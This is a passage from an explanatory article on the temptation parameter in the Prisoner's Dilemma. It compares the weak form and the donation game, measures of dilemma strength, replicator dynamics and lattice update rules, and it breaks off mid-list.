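# The temptation parameter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether findings about cooperation survive a change of update rule

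## The Prisoner's Dilemma as a game played by populations

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other one does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Biologists, economists and physicists use the game to study how cooperation can last among individuals who gain by exploiting one another. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, list examples including arms control and hermaphroditic fish that take turns producing eggs, which take more resources to make than sperm.

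In much of this work, a whole population plays the game, and players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Researchers raise one payoff, the temptation to defect, and record how high it can go before the cooperators die out. This threshold depends on how the players copy as well as on what they earn, so a value found under one copying rule may not hold under another.

### The four payoffs

The usual example has the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament in the late 1970s. The table shows what a player earns for each pair of choices.

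| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Any four numbers make a Prisoner's Dilemma if they keep the order T > R > P > S.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so defecting is better by T − R = 2, the gain from exploiting. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so defecting is better by P − S = 1, the loss a cooperator suffers from being exploited. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing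 alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether real players would learn to reach the equilibrium, and these two did not. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In a common version, two burglars get a year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years.

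Many definitions add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation is the best that two players can do together. With the standard numbers, the condition holds because two cooperators earn 6 between them, while a defector and a cooperator earn 5. If T were 7, two players who met repeatedly could take turns exploiting each other and each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get from cooperating every time.

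The condition also matters when the players meet only once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because they may choose at random. If each cooperates with probability p, independently of the other, the expected payoff to each is

p²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + (1 − p)²P.

When T + S is larger than 2R, lowering p slightly from 1 raises this sum. With T = 7 and the other payoffs unchanged, the sum is largest at p = 5/6, where it is about 3.08. The same formula gives the average payoff in a large population where a share p always cooperate, the rest always defect, and everyone meets at random. So if the condition fails, a population with some defectors earns more on average than one with none, and the share of cooperators no longer reliably indicates how well the population is doing.

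### From two reasoners to a population

The case for defection assumes players who can compare payoffs and act on the comparison. Evolutionary models don't require this reasoning. In the simplest models, each individual either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Biologists treat the payoff as reproductive success, with offspring inheriting their parent's strategy, while social scientists treat it as whatever people notice and envy in others, which leads them to imitate. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) interpret the same mathematical step both ways. Either one individual dies and another's offspring replaces it, or a learner gives up an old strategy and adopts a teacher's.

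These players have no memory, which rules out even Tit-for-Tat, the strategy that won both of Axelrod's tournaments by cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move. Because the players cannot reward or punish each other, any cooperation that survives must come from the payoffs, who meets whom, or how strategies spread.

The point of comparison for all such models is the well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, and so does a defector, which makes their average payoffs

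U_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and U_D = Tx + P(1 − x).

The replicator equation, the standard description of how strategies spread in a very large population, has each strategy grow in proportion to the difference between its own payoff and the population's average. For two strategies it comes to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone already plays the same strategy, since there is then nobody different to copy. Putting in the two payoffs gives

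dx/dt = −x(1 − x)[(T − R)x + (P − S)(1 − x)].

In a Prisoner's Dilemma both T − R and P − S are positive, so the bracket is positive and x falls to zero from any starting share below 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bracket is 1 + x. When nine players in ten cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6. When one in ten cooperates, the averages are 0.3 and 1.4. Defectors earn more than cooperators throughout the decline, while the population's average payoff drops from 2.89 to 1.29 and finally to 1.

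The two differences in the bracket matter at different stages. When nearly everyone cooperates, defectors multiply at a rate close to T − R, because almost everyone they meet cooperates. When cooperators are rare, they decline at a rate close to P − S, because almost everyone they meet defects. Varying only the temptation changes the first rate but not the second.

Szabó and Fáth reach the same end point as the replicator equation for players who copy each other with some noise, occasionally adopting a strategy that earns less. Cooperators die out regardless of the amount of noise or the number of games each player plays. This result depends on imitation, however. If players can adopt a strategy regardless of how many others use it, and sometimes pick the worse one by mistake, a minority of cooperators persists and rises towards one half as mistakes become more frequent. Finite populations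 also differ, because a less successful strategy can sometimes take over by chance alone.

### Players on a network

Few real populations are well mixed, because animals meet their neighbours and people meet their friends. A model can represent this by placing each player at a node of a network and letting it play only with the players it is linked to, called its neighbours. The number of neighbours a player has is its degree, k. A player normally adds up the payoffs from all k games before anyone changes strategy.

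The most common network is the square lattice, a grid with one player in each cell. A player's neighbours are either the four players whose cells share a side with its own (the von Neumann neighbourhood) or those four plus the four on the diagonals (the Moore neighbourhood). Modellers often join opposite edges of the grid so that every player has the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, with the Moore neighbourhood, a player in a corner has three neighbours and any other player on an edge has five.

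Networks of equal degree can still differ in their clustering coefficient, the proportion of possible links among a player's neighbours that exist. On the four-neighbour lattice it is zero, because no two neighbours of the same player are linked. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked, which gives a coefficient of about 0.43. Networks with the same degree and similar clustering can also differ in structure. If every player in a large population has four links to partners drawn at random, clustering is close to zero, as on the four-neighbour lattice, but the network has almost none of the lattice's short closed loops. In scale-free networks, degrees are very unequal, and a few players have an enormous number of neighbours. In a well-mixed population, every pair of players is linked.

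Cooperators might survive on a network because they can meet one another more often than defectors meet them. For example, a straight border might divide an eight-neighbour lattice into cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator in the front row has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 15. The defector opposite has three cooperators to exploit and earns more, 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 20. One row further back from the border, however, cooperators earn 24 and defectors only 8.

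How the border between cooperators and defectors moves depends on whom the players copy. If everyone copies the highest-scoring neighbour, the border stays where it is, because a front-row cooperator has a cooperator behind it earning 24, and a front-row defector has no neighbour earning more than its own 20. If each player instead compares itself with one neighbour picked at random, the defectors advance, because some front-row cooperators compare their 15 with a defector's 20 and switch, while no defector has a cooperating neighbour that earns more than it does. On the four-neighbour lattice, the same payoffs give a front-row cooperator 9 and a front-row defector 8, so the cooperators begin to gain ground under either rule.

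Szabó and Fáth analyse the border between cooperators and defectors when each player has eight neighbours and copies the best-scoring one. They use the simplified payoffs R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b. A cooperator in the front row earns 5, the cooperator behind it earns 8, and a defector in the front row earns 3b. Cooperators therefore advance when b is below 5/3, the border stays still when b is between 5/3 and 8/3, and defectors advance when b is above 8/3.

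On the lattice, cooperators' survival depends more on how tightly they are grouped than on how many there are. Under the best-neighbour rule and the standard payoffs, a three-by-three block of cooperators can survive when surrounded by defectors, because the player in the middle earns 24, all the others in the block touch it, and no defector outside earns more than 20. A two-by-two block disappears in one step, since its members earn 9 each and defectors alongside earn 16. A random starting pattern with few cooperators rarely contains a large enough block, so the players' starting positions can determine whether any cooperation remains at the end. Defection can also spread on the lattice. A single defector among cooperators earns 40, and all eight of its neighbours copy it. The patch of defectors then keeps growing from its corners, where a defector touches five cooperators and earns 28.

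### The curve of cooperation against temptation

Such calculations can predict what happens to regular shapes, but for anything less regular researchers use simulations. They place cooperators and defectors on the network at random, often in equal numbers, and let them play and revise their strategies until the share of cooperators stops drifting. They average that share over a long period, then raise the temptation slightly and start again. The usual result is a curve of the long-run share of cooperators against temptation, which is used to find the point where the share drops to zero.

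*Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) reproduces one setting from a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Robert May. The payoffs are T = 1.85, R = 1 and P = S = 0, 90% of players cooperate at the start, and each player copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Patches of cooperators and defectors grow, collide and break up, and the share of cooperators stays around 0.318 for most starting patterns. Each player also plays a game against itself, which adds one point to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. This raises the limit below which a straight border of cooperators can advance from T = 5/3 to T = 2. Without self-play, such a border could not advance at T = 1.85.

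Every curve of this kind depends on two choices. One is the payoff form, which determines which of the four payoffs stay fixed while the temptation T changes. Nowak and May used the weak form, in which T is the only free number. The other common form, the donation game, calculates the payoffs from the cost of helping and the benefit of being helped. The payoff form also determines which other games are close by, since changing one payoff can break the ordering T > R > P > S.

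Two of these neighbouring games have names, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, T is greater than R and S is greater than P, so the best reply is the opposite of what the other player does. For example, two stranded drivers would each prefer that the other clear the road, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. A well-mixed population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In the stag hunt, R is greater than T and P is greater than S, so the best reply is to do what the other player does. For example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A well-mixed population ends up all cooperating or all defecting, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

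The other choice is the update rule, which determines whether players keep or change their strategies after collecting their payoffs. Szabó and Fáth plot two curves for the eight-neighbour lattice, both with the same weak-form payoffs and no games against oneself. When all players revise at once and copy their best neighbour, cooperators and defectors still invade each other's territory at temptations b between 8/5 and 5/3. When players revise one at a time, each comparing itself with a random neighbour and copying with a little noise, cooperation ends at a much lower b. In one of their simulations of this kind, cooperators are close to extinction at b = 1.036, surviving only in scattered colonies. The two curves differ in both the timing of revisions and the way players copy, so comparing them does not show how much of the gap is due to each.

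## From four payoffs to two, and from two to one

A modeller can fix two of the four payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by choosing a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. That leaves two numbers to describe the game itself. A curve of cooperation against temptation shows only one of them on its horizontal axis, so the modeller must also decide how to set the other as the temptation rises.

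### Fixing the zero and the unit

Subtracting P from every payoff makes mutual defection worth 0. Dividing the results by R − P then makes mutual cooperation worth 1. The temptation becomes (T − P)/(R − P), and the sucker's payoff becomes (S − P)/(R − P). For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, subtracting 1 gives 4, 2, 0 and −1, and dividing by 2 gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

Neither step changes which choice has the higher payoff. The subtraction leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged, and the division shrinks them all in the same proportion. In the replicator equation for these payoffs, the bracket 1 + x becomes (1 + x)/2, so cooperators decline along the same path but take twice as long. The division does affect results under some update rules that depend on the size of payoffs, such as those that compare payoff differences with a fixed amount of noise.

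The method requires R to be larger than P, since otherwise the division would fail or reverse the ranking. Hauert (2002) points out in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* that this excludes very little. If mutual defection has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, one can swap the names of the two strategies.

### The payoff plane

With R fixed at 1 and P at 0, each game is a point on a plane. Hauert puts S on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. The lines S = 0 and T = 1 divide the plane into four regions. The better reply to a defector is to cooperate when S > 0 and to defect when S < 0. The better reply to a cooperator is to defect when T > 1 and to cooperate when T < 1.

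| Quarter of the plane | Game | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper left: S < 0, T > 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Everyone defects |
| Upper right: S > 0, T > 1 | Snowdrift game | A stable mixture, with a share S/(S + T − 1) of cooperators |
| Lower left: S < 0, T < 1 | Stag hunt | Everyone cooperates if the starting share of cooperators is above S/(S + T − 1), and everyone defects if it is below |
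| Lower right: S > 0, T < 1 | Harmony game | Everyone cooperates |

In the harmony game, cooperating pays better whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

The same formula gives the stable mixture in the snowdrift game and the threshold in the stag hunt. In a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.25, the stable mixture is two thirds cooperators. In a stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.75, cooperators spread only if they start above two thirds of the population.

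Hauert divides the plane further, into 12 regions, one for each way of ranking the four payoffs when R is above P. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in its quarter, because S < 0 and T > 1 allow only one ranking. Many definitions add a second condition, 2R > T + S, whose boundary is the diagonal T + S = 2 that crosses this quarter. The standard payoffs lie below the diagonal, at S = −0.5 and T = 2. Raising the original temptation from 5 to 7 moves the game above it, to T = 3.

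Some recent papers keep both dimensions. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) varies T − R and S − P between −1 and 1 to cover all four games on a lattice. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range but measures the second quantity as P − S, so that both numbers are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two conventions are easy to mix up. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (Richter, 2019) defines the second quantity from P − S but places the snowdrift game where both numbers are positive, which by that definition is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

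### Two lines through the plane

To describe a game with one number, a modeller has to hold S fixed or make it depend on T. Either choice restricts the model to games on one line through the plane.

The weak form holds S at 0. According to *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999), Nowak and May took the case P = S, the limit between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, and set this shared value to 0 and R to 1. That left T, now written b, as the only free payoff. In the plane, the weak form runs straight up from the point S = 0, T = 1, along the border between the two games. On this line, cooperating and defecting both earn 0 against a defector, so the last inequality in the strict order T > R > P > S does not hold.

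The donation game instead ties the two payoffs together. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c, and a defector does nothing. (Here b is the benefit, not the temptation of the weak form.) The four payoffs are

T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

P is already 0, so only the division by R − P = b − c remains. With r = c/(b − c), the temptation becomes

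b/(b − c) = 1 + c/(b − c) = 1 + r,

and the sucker's payoff becomes −c/(b − c) = −r. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, use this version, which they adopt "for simplicity". If helping costs 1 and brings the other player 3, then r = 0.5, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. As r grows, the game moves up and to the left in equal steps, along the line T + S = 1.

Donation games are the Prisoner's Dilemmas in which T − R equals P − S, because defecting saves a player the cost c whatever the other player does. Berger (2009), in *Simple scaling of cooperation in donor-recipient games*, uses this property to count the free parameters. A Prisoner's Dilemma has four, and this restriction removes one, leaving the benefit b, the cost c and a background payoff that everyone receives. Setting the background payoff to zero leaves b and c, and measuring all payoffs in units of c leaves only the ratio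 b/c.

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie between the two lines, where the loss from being exploited is more than zero but less than the gain from exploiting. Their normalised S is −0.5, whereas in the weak form it is 0. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, whereas in a donation game the two gains are equal. A modeller can move the game onto the weak line by raising S from 0 to 1, or onto the donation line by lowering T from 5 to 4. The second change gives a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a background payoff of 1. Unlike the subtraction and division, either change produces a different game.

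Payoffs that look unrelated to the donation game can lie on its line. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, fix both T − R and P − S at 1 and weaken the dilemma by increasing R − P. After normalisation, this is the donation game with r = 1/(R − P). Their standard payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give r = 1, and raising R − P to 4 would give r = 0.25. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) varies the payoffs in the same way.

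The two lines meet at S = 0, T = 1, where neither choice has an advantage. If r falls below zero, the donation line passes through this point into the harmony game, without entering the snowdrift game or the stag hunt. *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) accordingly treats r = 0 as the boundary between the harmony game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The weak line, extended below T = 1, follows the border between the harmony game and the stag hunt.

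### Measuring how hard a dilemma is

Researchers often want to say that one dilemma is harder than another, and they have proposed several measures. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015), in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, use a pair of numbers,

(T − R)/(R − P) and (P − S)/(R − P).

The first is the gain from exploiting and the second is the loss from being exploited, each divided by what two players gain by both cooperating instead of both defecting. When R = 1 and P = 0, they equal T − 1 and −S, the distances by which the game lies above and to the left of the point where the lines meet.

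Earlier work had used the plain differences T − R and P − S. According to Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, these are enough for a very large well-mixed population but may not be once a model adds something that supports cooperation, such as repeated meetings. Their payoffs for repeated play show why. Suppose that two players meet again after each round with probability w. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn R in every round, which comes to R/(1 − w) on average. Someone who always defects against Tit-for-Tat earns T once and P from then on, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Tit-for-Tat can resist the defector if the first total is larger, which requires

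w > (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation requires a probability above 1/2 that the players meet again. With payoffs of 12, 10, 1 and 0, the plain differences are still 2 and 1, but a probability above 2/11 is enough because a defector forgoes much more in later rounds. The scaled gain from exploiting, however, falls from 1 to 2/9.

Wang, Kokubo and colleagues prove that their pair determines which strategies are stable in very large well-mixed populations under five mechanisms that support cooperation, including repeated play and kinship. In simulations, the pair also works on networks, except those where players have very different numbers of neighbours. Mobilia (2015), in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, agrees that the pair improves on the older parameters in finite populations, but leaves open whether it helps when selection is strong or when players have more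 strategies.

However, a pair of numbers is not always enough to determine which of two games is harder. One game is clearly harder than another if both of its numbers are larger. If one number is larger and the other smaller, the ranking depends on how the two are weighted.

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who studied the game in laboratory experiments in the 1960s, instead used a single index, (R − P)/(T − S). In a Prisoner's Dilemma it lies between 0 and 1, and higher values are supposed to favour cooperation, though it takes experiments to show whether people respond that way. Richter's algebra shows that the reciprocal of the index equals 1 plus the sum of the two numbers in the scaled pair, so the index gives equal weight to the gain from exploiting and the loss from being exploited.

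For donation games, many authors use the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, prefer it to the older b/c because c/b rises as the dilemma gets harder and stays between 0 and 1. The table gives all these measures for the two lines and for the standard payoffs.

| Game | (T − R)/(R − P) | (P − S)/(R − P) | (R − P)/(T − S) | c/b |
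| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak form, temptation b | b − 1 | 0 | 1/b | Not defined |
| Donation game, r = c/(b − c) | r | r | 1/(1 + 2r) | r/(1 + r) |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not defined |

The last column has gaps because the weak form and the standard payoffs have no single cost of cooperating. In a donation game, (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S) both equal c/b. For the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first ratio is 1/2 and the second is 1/3. For the weak form, the first is (b − 1)/b and the second is 0, however high the temptation.

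Papers also use the letter r, and the phrase "cost-to-benefit ratio", for two different quantities. Wang, Li and colleagues define r as c/b. Sakamoto and Ueda (2024), in *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, also call r the cost-to-benefit ratio, but their payoffs of 1 + r and −r make it c/(b − c). If helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 2, c/b is 0.5 and c/(b − c) is 1. The two are nearly equal when the cost is a small fraction of the benefit. Hauert and Szabó find that on a four-neighbour lattice where players copy random neighbours with a little noise, cooperators die out when c/(b − c) reaches about 0.0211. That corresponds to a c/b of about 0.0207, a normalised temptation of about 1.021, or a benefit about 48 times the cost.

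Along either line, every defined measure that varies ranks the games in the same order. The measures can disagree when the games come from different lines. For example, Rapoport and Chammah's index is 0.4 for the standard payoffs, a weak form with temptation 2.5, and a donation game with b = 7 and c = 3, but the other measures differ.

| Game | Normalised T and S | Scaled gain from exploiting | Scaled loss from being exploited | Chance of meeting again needed by Tit-for-Tat |
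| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak form, temptation 2.5 | 2.5 and 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Above 0.6 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Donation game, b = 7, c = 3 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Above 0.43 |

The weak form is the hardest of the three games for cooperation when measured by the gain from exploiting, and the easiest when measured by the loss from being exploited. In a well-mixed population where half the players cooperate, the bracket of the replicator equation is 0.75 for all three games, so an index that weights the two quantities equally gives them the same value. The bracket stays at 0.75 for the donation game at any share of cooperators, but for the weak form it is twice as large when nearly everyone cooperates and approaches zero when cooperators are rare.

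The right weights also depend on the question. Pi and colleagues study large networks where each player has k neighbours, payoffs have only a slight effect, and neighbours compete to fill the place of a player who dies. A single cooperator is then more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators if the scaled pair adds up to less than 2/(k − 1). For this comparison, Rapoport and Chammah's index is all we need to know about the payoffs. The weights are unequal if we instead ask whether a cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by pure chance. With four neighbours, the weights on the loss from being exploited and the gain from exploiting are then in the ratio 23 to 13.

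### Why modellers settle for one number

One reason to use fewer payoff parameters is that plots have few axes. Sakamoto and Ueda reduce the game to r "for simplicity", then map the share of cooperators against r and the amount of noise in copying. Wang, Li and colleagues add a third strategy with two adjustable settings, which take up both axes of their maps, so they draw separate maps for r = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. If S and T varied independently, either paper would need a grid of maps.

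Covering the plane also takes many more simulations. Hauert varied S and T from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.2, which gives 2,601 games, and ran each game ten times. Repeating this for every combination of two neighbourhoods, two ways of timing the revisions, three copying rules and two starting shares of cooperators took more than 600,000 runs. Varying T alone in the same steps would have taken about 12,000.

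Keeping an established form also lets authors build on earlier results. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) uses the weak form with players who copy their best neighbour, as Nowak and May did. It can therefore reuse an earlier result that, on their lattice, defectors cannot invade rectangular blocks of cooperators at least three players on each side when T is between 5/3 and 8/3. Wang, Li and colleagues first reproduce the known curve for the ordinary donation game, which gives them a baseline for any change after they add the third strategy.

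For mathematical work, the donation game has the further advantage that the gap between the two strategies stays constant. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, study an institution that rewards cooperators. In a well-mixed population of N players, a cooperator earns less than a defector by

c + b/(N − 1),

no matter how many others cooperate. The second term appears because cooperators cannot receive their own help. If the institution adds the same reward θ to every cooperator's payoff, it narrows the gap equally in every state of the population. The reward needed for a long-run share ω of cooperators is then

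θ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β),

where β is the selection strength, which measures how strongly payoffs steer copying. For a target of one half, the logarithm is zero and the reward exactly cancels the gap. In the weak form, the gap would widen with each additional cooperator, so no fixed reward could cancel it in every state.

However, Nguyen and colleagues switch to the weak form for their lattice simulations, with temptations above 1 and up to 2. The two lines meet only where there is no dilemma, so the simulations include none of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in their formulas.

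## What the temptation-only form keeps and what it loses

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of relationship and interaction in cooperative dynamical multiplex networks*, use the weak form, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, to model players whose relationships strengthen or weaken depending on how they treat each other. They choose it because it is simple while "keeping the essence of the social frustration". Much of the dilemma remains, but with P equal to S, a cooperator no longer loses anything by being exploited, which changes the game's equilibria and how quickly cooperators die out.

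### What b measures

Two cooperators still earn more than two defectors, 1 each instead of 0, and a player who meets a cooperator gains by defecting as long as b is above 1. Raising b increases that gain and leaves the other three payoffs alone, so the games can be ranked from mild to severe by b alone. In a well-mixed population, cooperators still die out from any starting share below 1.

Xiong and colleagues vary b from 1 to 2, a common range. At b = 1, defecting against a cooperator yields no more than cooperating. The upper end comes from the condition 2R > T + S, which Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein include in their definition of the game in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. With R = 1 and S = 0, this condition becomes b < 2. On some lattices, compact blocks of cooperators can survive beyond this limit, up to b = 8/3.

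When b is below 1, cooperating earns more than defecting against a cooperator and the same against a defector. Cooperators then take over a well-mixed population from any starting share above zero. In *Dynamically generated cyclic dominance in spatial prisoner's dilemma games*, Szolnoki, Wang and colleagues (2010) extend b down to 0 and call the part below 1 the stag-hunt region. Strictly, these games lie on the border between the stag hunt and the harmony game.

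On a lattice, however, defectors can survive at values of b below 1. A lone defector with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8b, while each of those neighbours earns 7, so the defector earns more whenever b is above 7/8. Szabó and Fáth show a simulation at b = 0.95 in which players revise one at a time and copy with a little noise. A lone defector spreads to a neighbouring cell, but the two defectors then reduce each other's income and one of them soon disappears. If the newer one survives, the defector has in effect moved by one cell. Defectors therefore wander across the lattice, occasionally splitting in two or colliding. In one of Szolnoki and colleagues' models, where players who have just switched strategy are reluctant to switch again, defectors survive even at b = 0.8. A curve that starts at b = 1 can therefore start below full cooperation.

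### A tie against defectors

In the weak form, both choices earn 0 against a defector, so defection only weakly dominates cooperation. It is never worse and sometimes better. Barnett (2013) therefore argues in *Spatial Reciprocity and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the payoffs are not those of a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

The tie also creates new equilibria. Suppose Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Ann earns b and would earn only 1 by cooperating. Bob earns 0 and would still earn 0 by defecting. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the same pair of choices with the roles reversed. As long as Ann defects, the pair is also in equilibrium if Bob cooperates with any fixed probability, so mutual defection is one end of a continuous range of equilibria.

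The table compares the weak form with two games on either side of it, all with T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0.

| Game | S | Equilibria without random choice | Long-run share of cooperators in a well-mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.1 | Both defect | 0 |
| Weak form | 0 | Both defect, or one cooperates and the other defects | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | 0.1 | One cooperates and the other defects | 1/6 |

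The weak form has the equilibria of both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the long run, cooperators die out, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the snowdrift game's stable share of cooperators, S/(S + T − 1), falls to zero as S does.

A population of defectors can still resist a few cooperators, but only barely. Against a defector, a cooperator earns the same as another defector would. Cooperators fall behind only when they meet each other, because they earn 1 where a defector would have earned b, and these meetings become less frequent as cooperators become rarer. Models in which players choose a best reply instead of copying others also need a rule for breaking the tie between cooperating and defecting against a defector.

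### How fast cooperators disappear

With P − S equal to zero, the replicator equation for the weak form becomes

dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x),

where x is the share of cooperators. For the donation game with r = c/(b − c), where b is now the benefit, it is

dx/dt = −r x(1 − x).

In the weak form, the rate at which cooperators decline has an extra factor of x, their share of the population. Once cooperators are rare, x is roughly 1/((b − 1)t) after a long time t, so it halves only when the elapsed time doubles. In the donation game the share falls exponentially, halving at equal intervals.

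Integrating the two equations gives the time that cooperators take to fall from a share x₀ to a smaller share x₁. In the donation game it is L/r, where

L = ln[x₀(1 − x₁)/(x₁(1 − x₀))].

In the weak form it is

(1/x₁ − 1/x₀ + L)/(b − 1).

For a fall from 10% to 1%, L is ln 11, or about 2.4. If the temptation is 1.5 in both games, b − 1 and r are both 0.5. The fall takes 2.4/0.5, or about 5 time units, in the donation game, and (90 + 2.4)/0.5, or about 185, in the weak form. The next table adds a game with the same temptation and a sucker's payoff of −0.01, which makes it a strict Prisoner's Dilemma very close to the weak form.

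| Fall in the share of cooperators | Weak form, S = 0 | S = −0.01 | Donation game, S = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% to 90% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 90% to 10% | 26.6 | 24.8 | 8.8 |
| 10% to 1% | 185 | 96 | 4.8 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 1,805 | 196 | 4.6 |

The three games are almost indistinguishable while nearly everyone cooperates, but they differ once cooperators become rare. If an exploited cooperator loses one hundredth of the reward, cooperators fall from 10% to 1% of the population in half the time, and the next stage is shortened by nearly nine tenths. If S were 0.01 instead, the game would be a snowdrift game and cooperators would never fall below about 2%.

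Szabó and Fáth describe the decline of cooperators under imitation as algebraic, meaning it follows a power of time. This is correct for the weak form, but when P is greater than S, the decline becomes exponential once cooperators are rare. The difference matters when deciding how long to run a simulation. Starting from equal numbers of cooperators and defectors with b = 1.5, a well-mixed population in the weak form still has about 2% cooperators after 100 time units, although they will eventually die out. In the donation game with the same temptation, practically none would remain.

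The border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game stands out in finite populations too. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, study a well-mixed population of N players that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Players with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a player picked at random. One strategy eventually dies out. The time this takes grows like ln N in most of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exponentially with N in most of the snowdrift game, and like the square root of N on the border. Going from 100 players to 10,000 doubles ln N but multiplies the square root by ten.

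In the weak form, cooperators decline slowly because selection against them weakens as they become rare. Once their share falls to around 1/√N, chance matters about as much as selection. Selection takes a time of order √N to bring them down to that share, and chance takes about as long to remove the rest, so extinction takes a time of order √N in total.

Games close to the border behave the same way, but the range of games that are close enough shrinks as the population grows. By Cremer and colleagues' formula, when T − R is 1, this range extends to a difference between S and P of about 0.1 for 100 players and about 0.01 for 10,000. So in a Prisoner's Dilemma where S is only slightly below P, the weak form can represent how long cooperators last in a small population but is a poor guide to it in a large one.

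### Small changes to P and S

The usual defence of the weak form is that it approximates a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) first gives two defectors a "very small positive payoff", ε, which restores the order T > R > P > S, and then lets ε go to zero so that b is the only parameter. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (Alfaro and Sanjuán, 2024) likewise says that a tiny positive P leads to the same conclusions.

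Szabó and Fáth instead reach the weak form by raising a negative S to zero. They report that Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour on a lattice with S = 0 as with S below zero, but they limit this claim to values of S very close to zero.

When players copy their best neighbour, a small enough change in P or S makes no difference for most values of b, because only the ranking of the scores matters. On the eight-neighbour lattice without self-play, a cooperator in the weak form scores a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector scores a multiple of b. Unless b has one of the few values at which a cooperator and a defector tie on a positive score, there is a smallest gap between their scores. A change in P or S too small to close this gap leaves every decision the same, so the lattice goes through exactly the same patterns. The tie at zero has no effect, because a defector next to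 any cooperator earns at least b.

The same kind of arithmetic shows how small the change must be. Take the case in which cooperators and defectors keep invading each other's territory. Two movements produce this pattern:

- Cooperators advance across straight borders. With P = 0, a front-row cooperator earns 5 + 3S and the defector opposite earns 3T, so this requires T < 5/3 + S.
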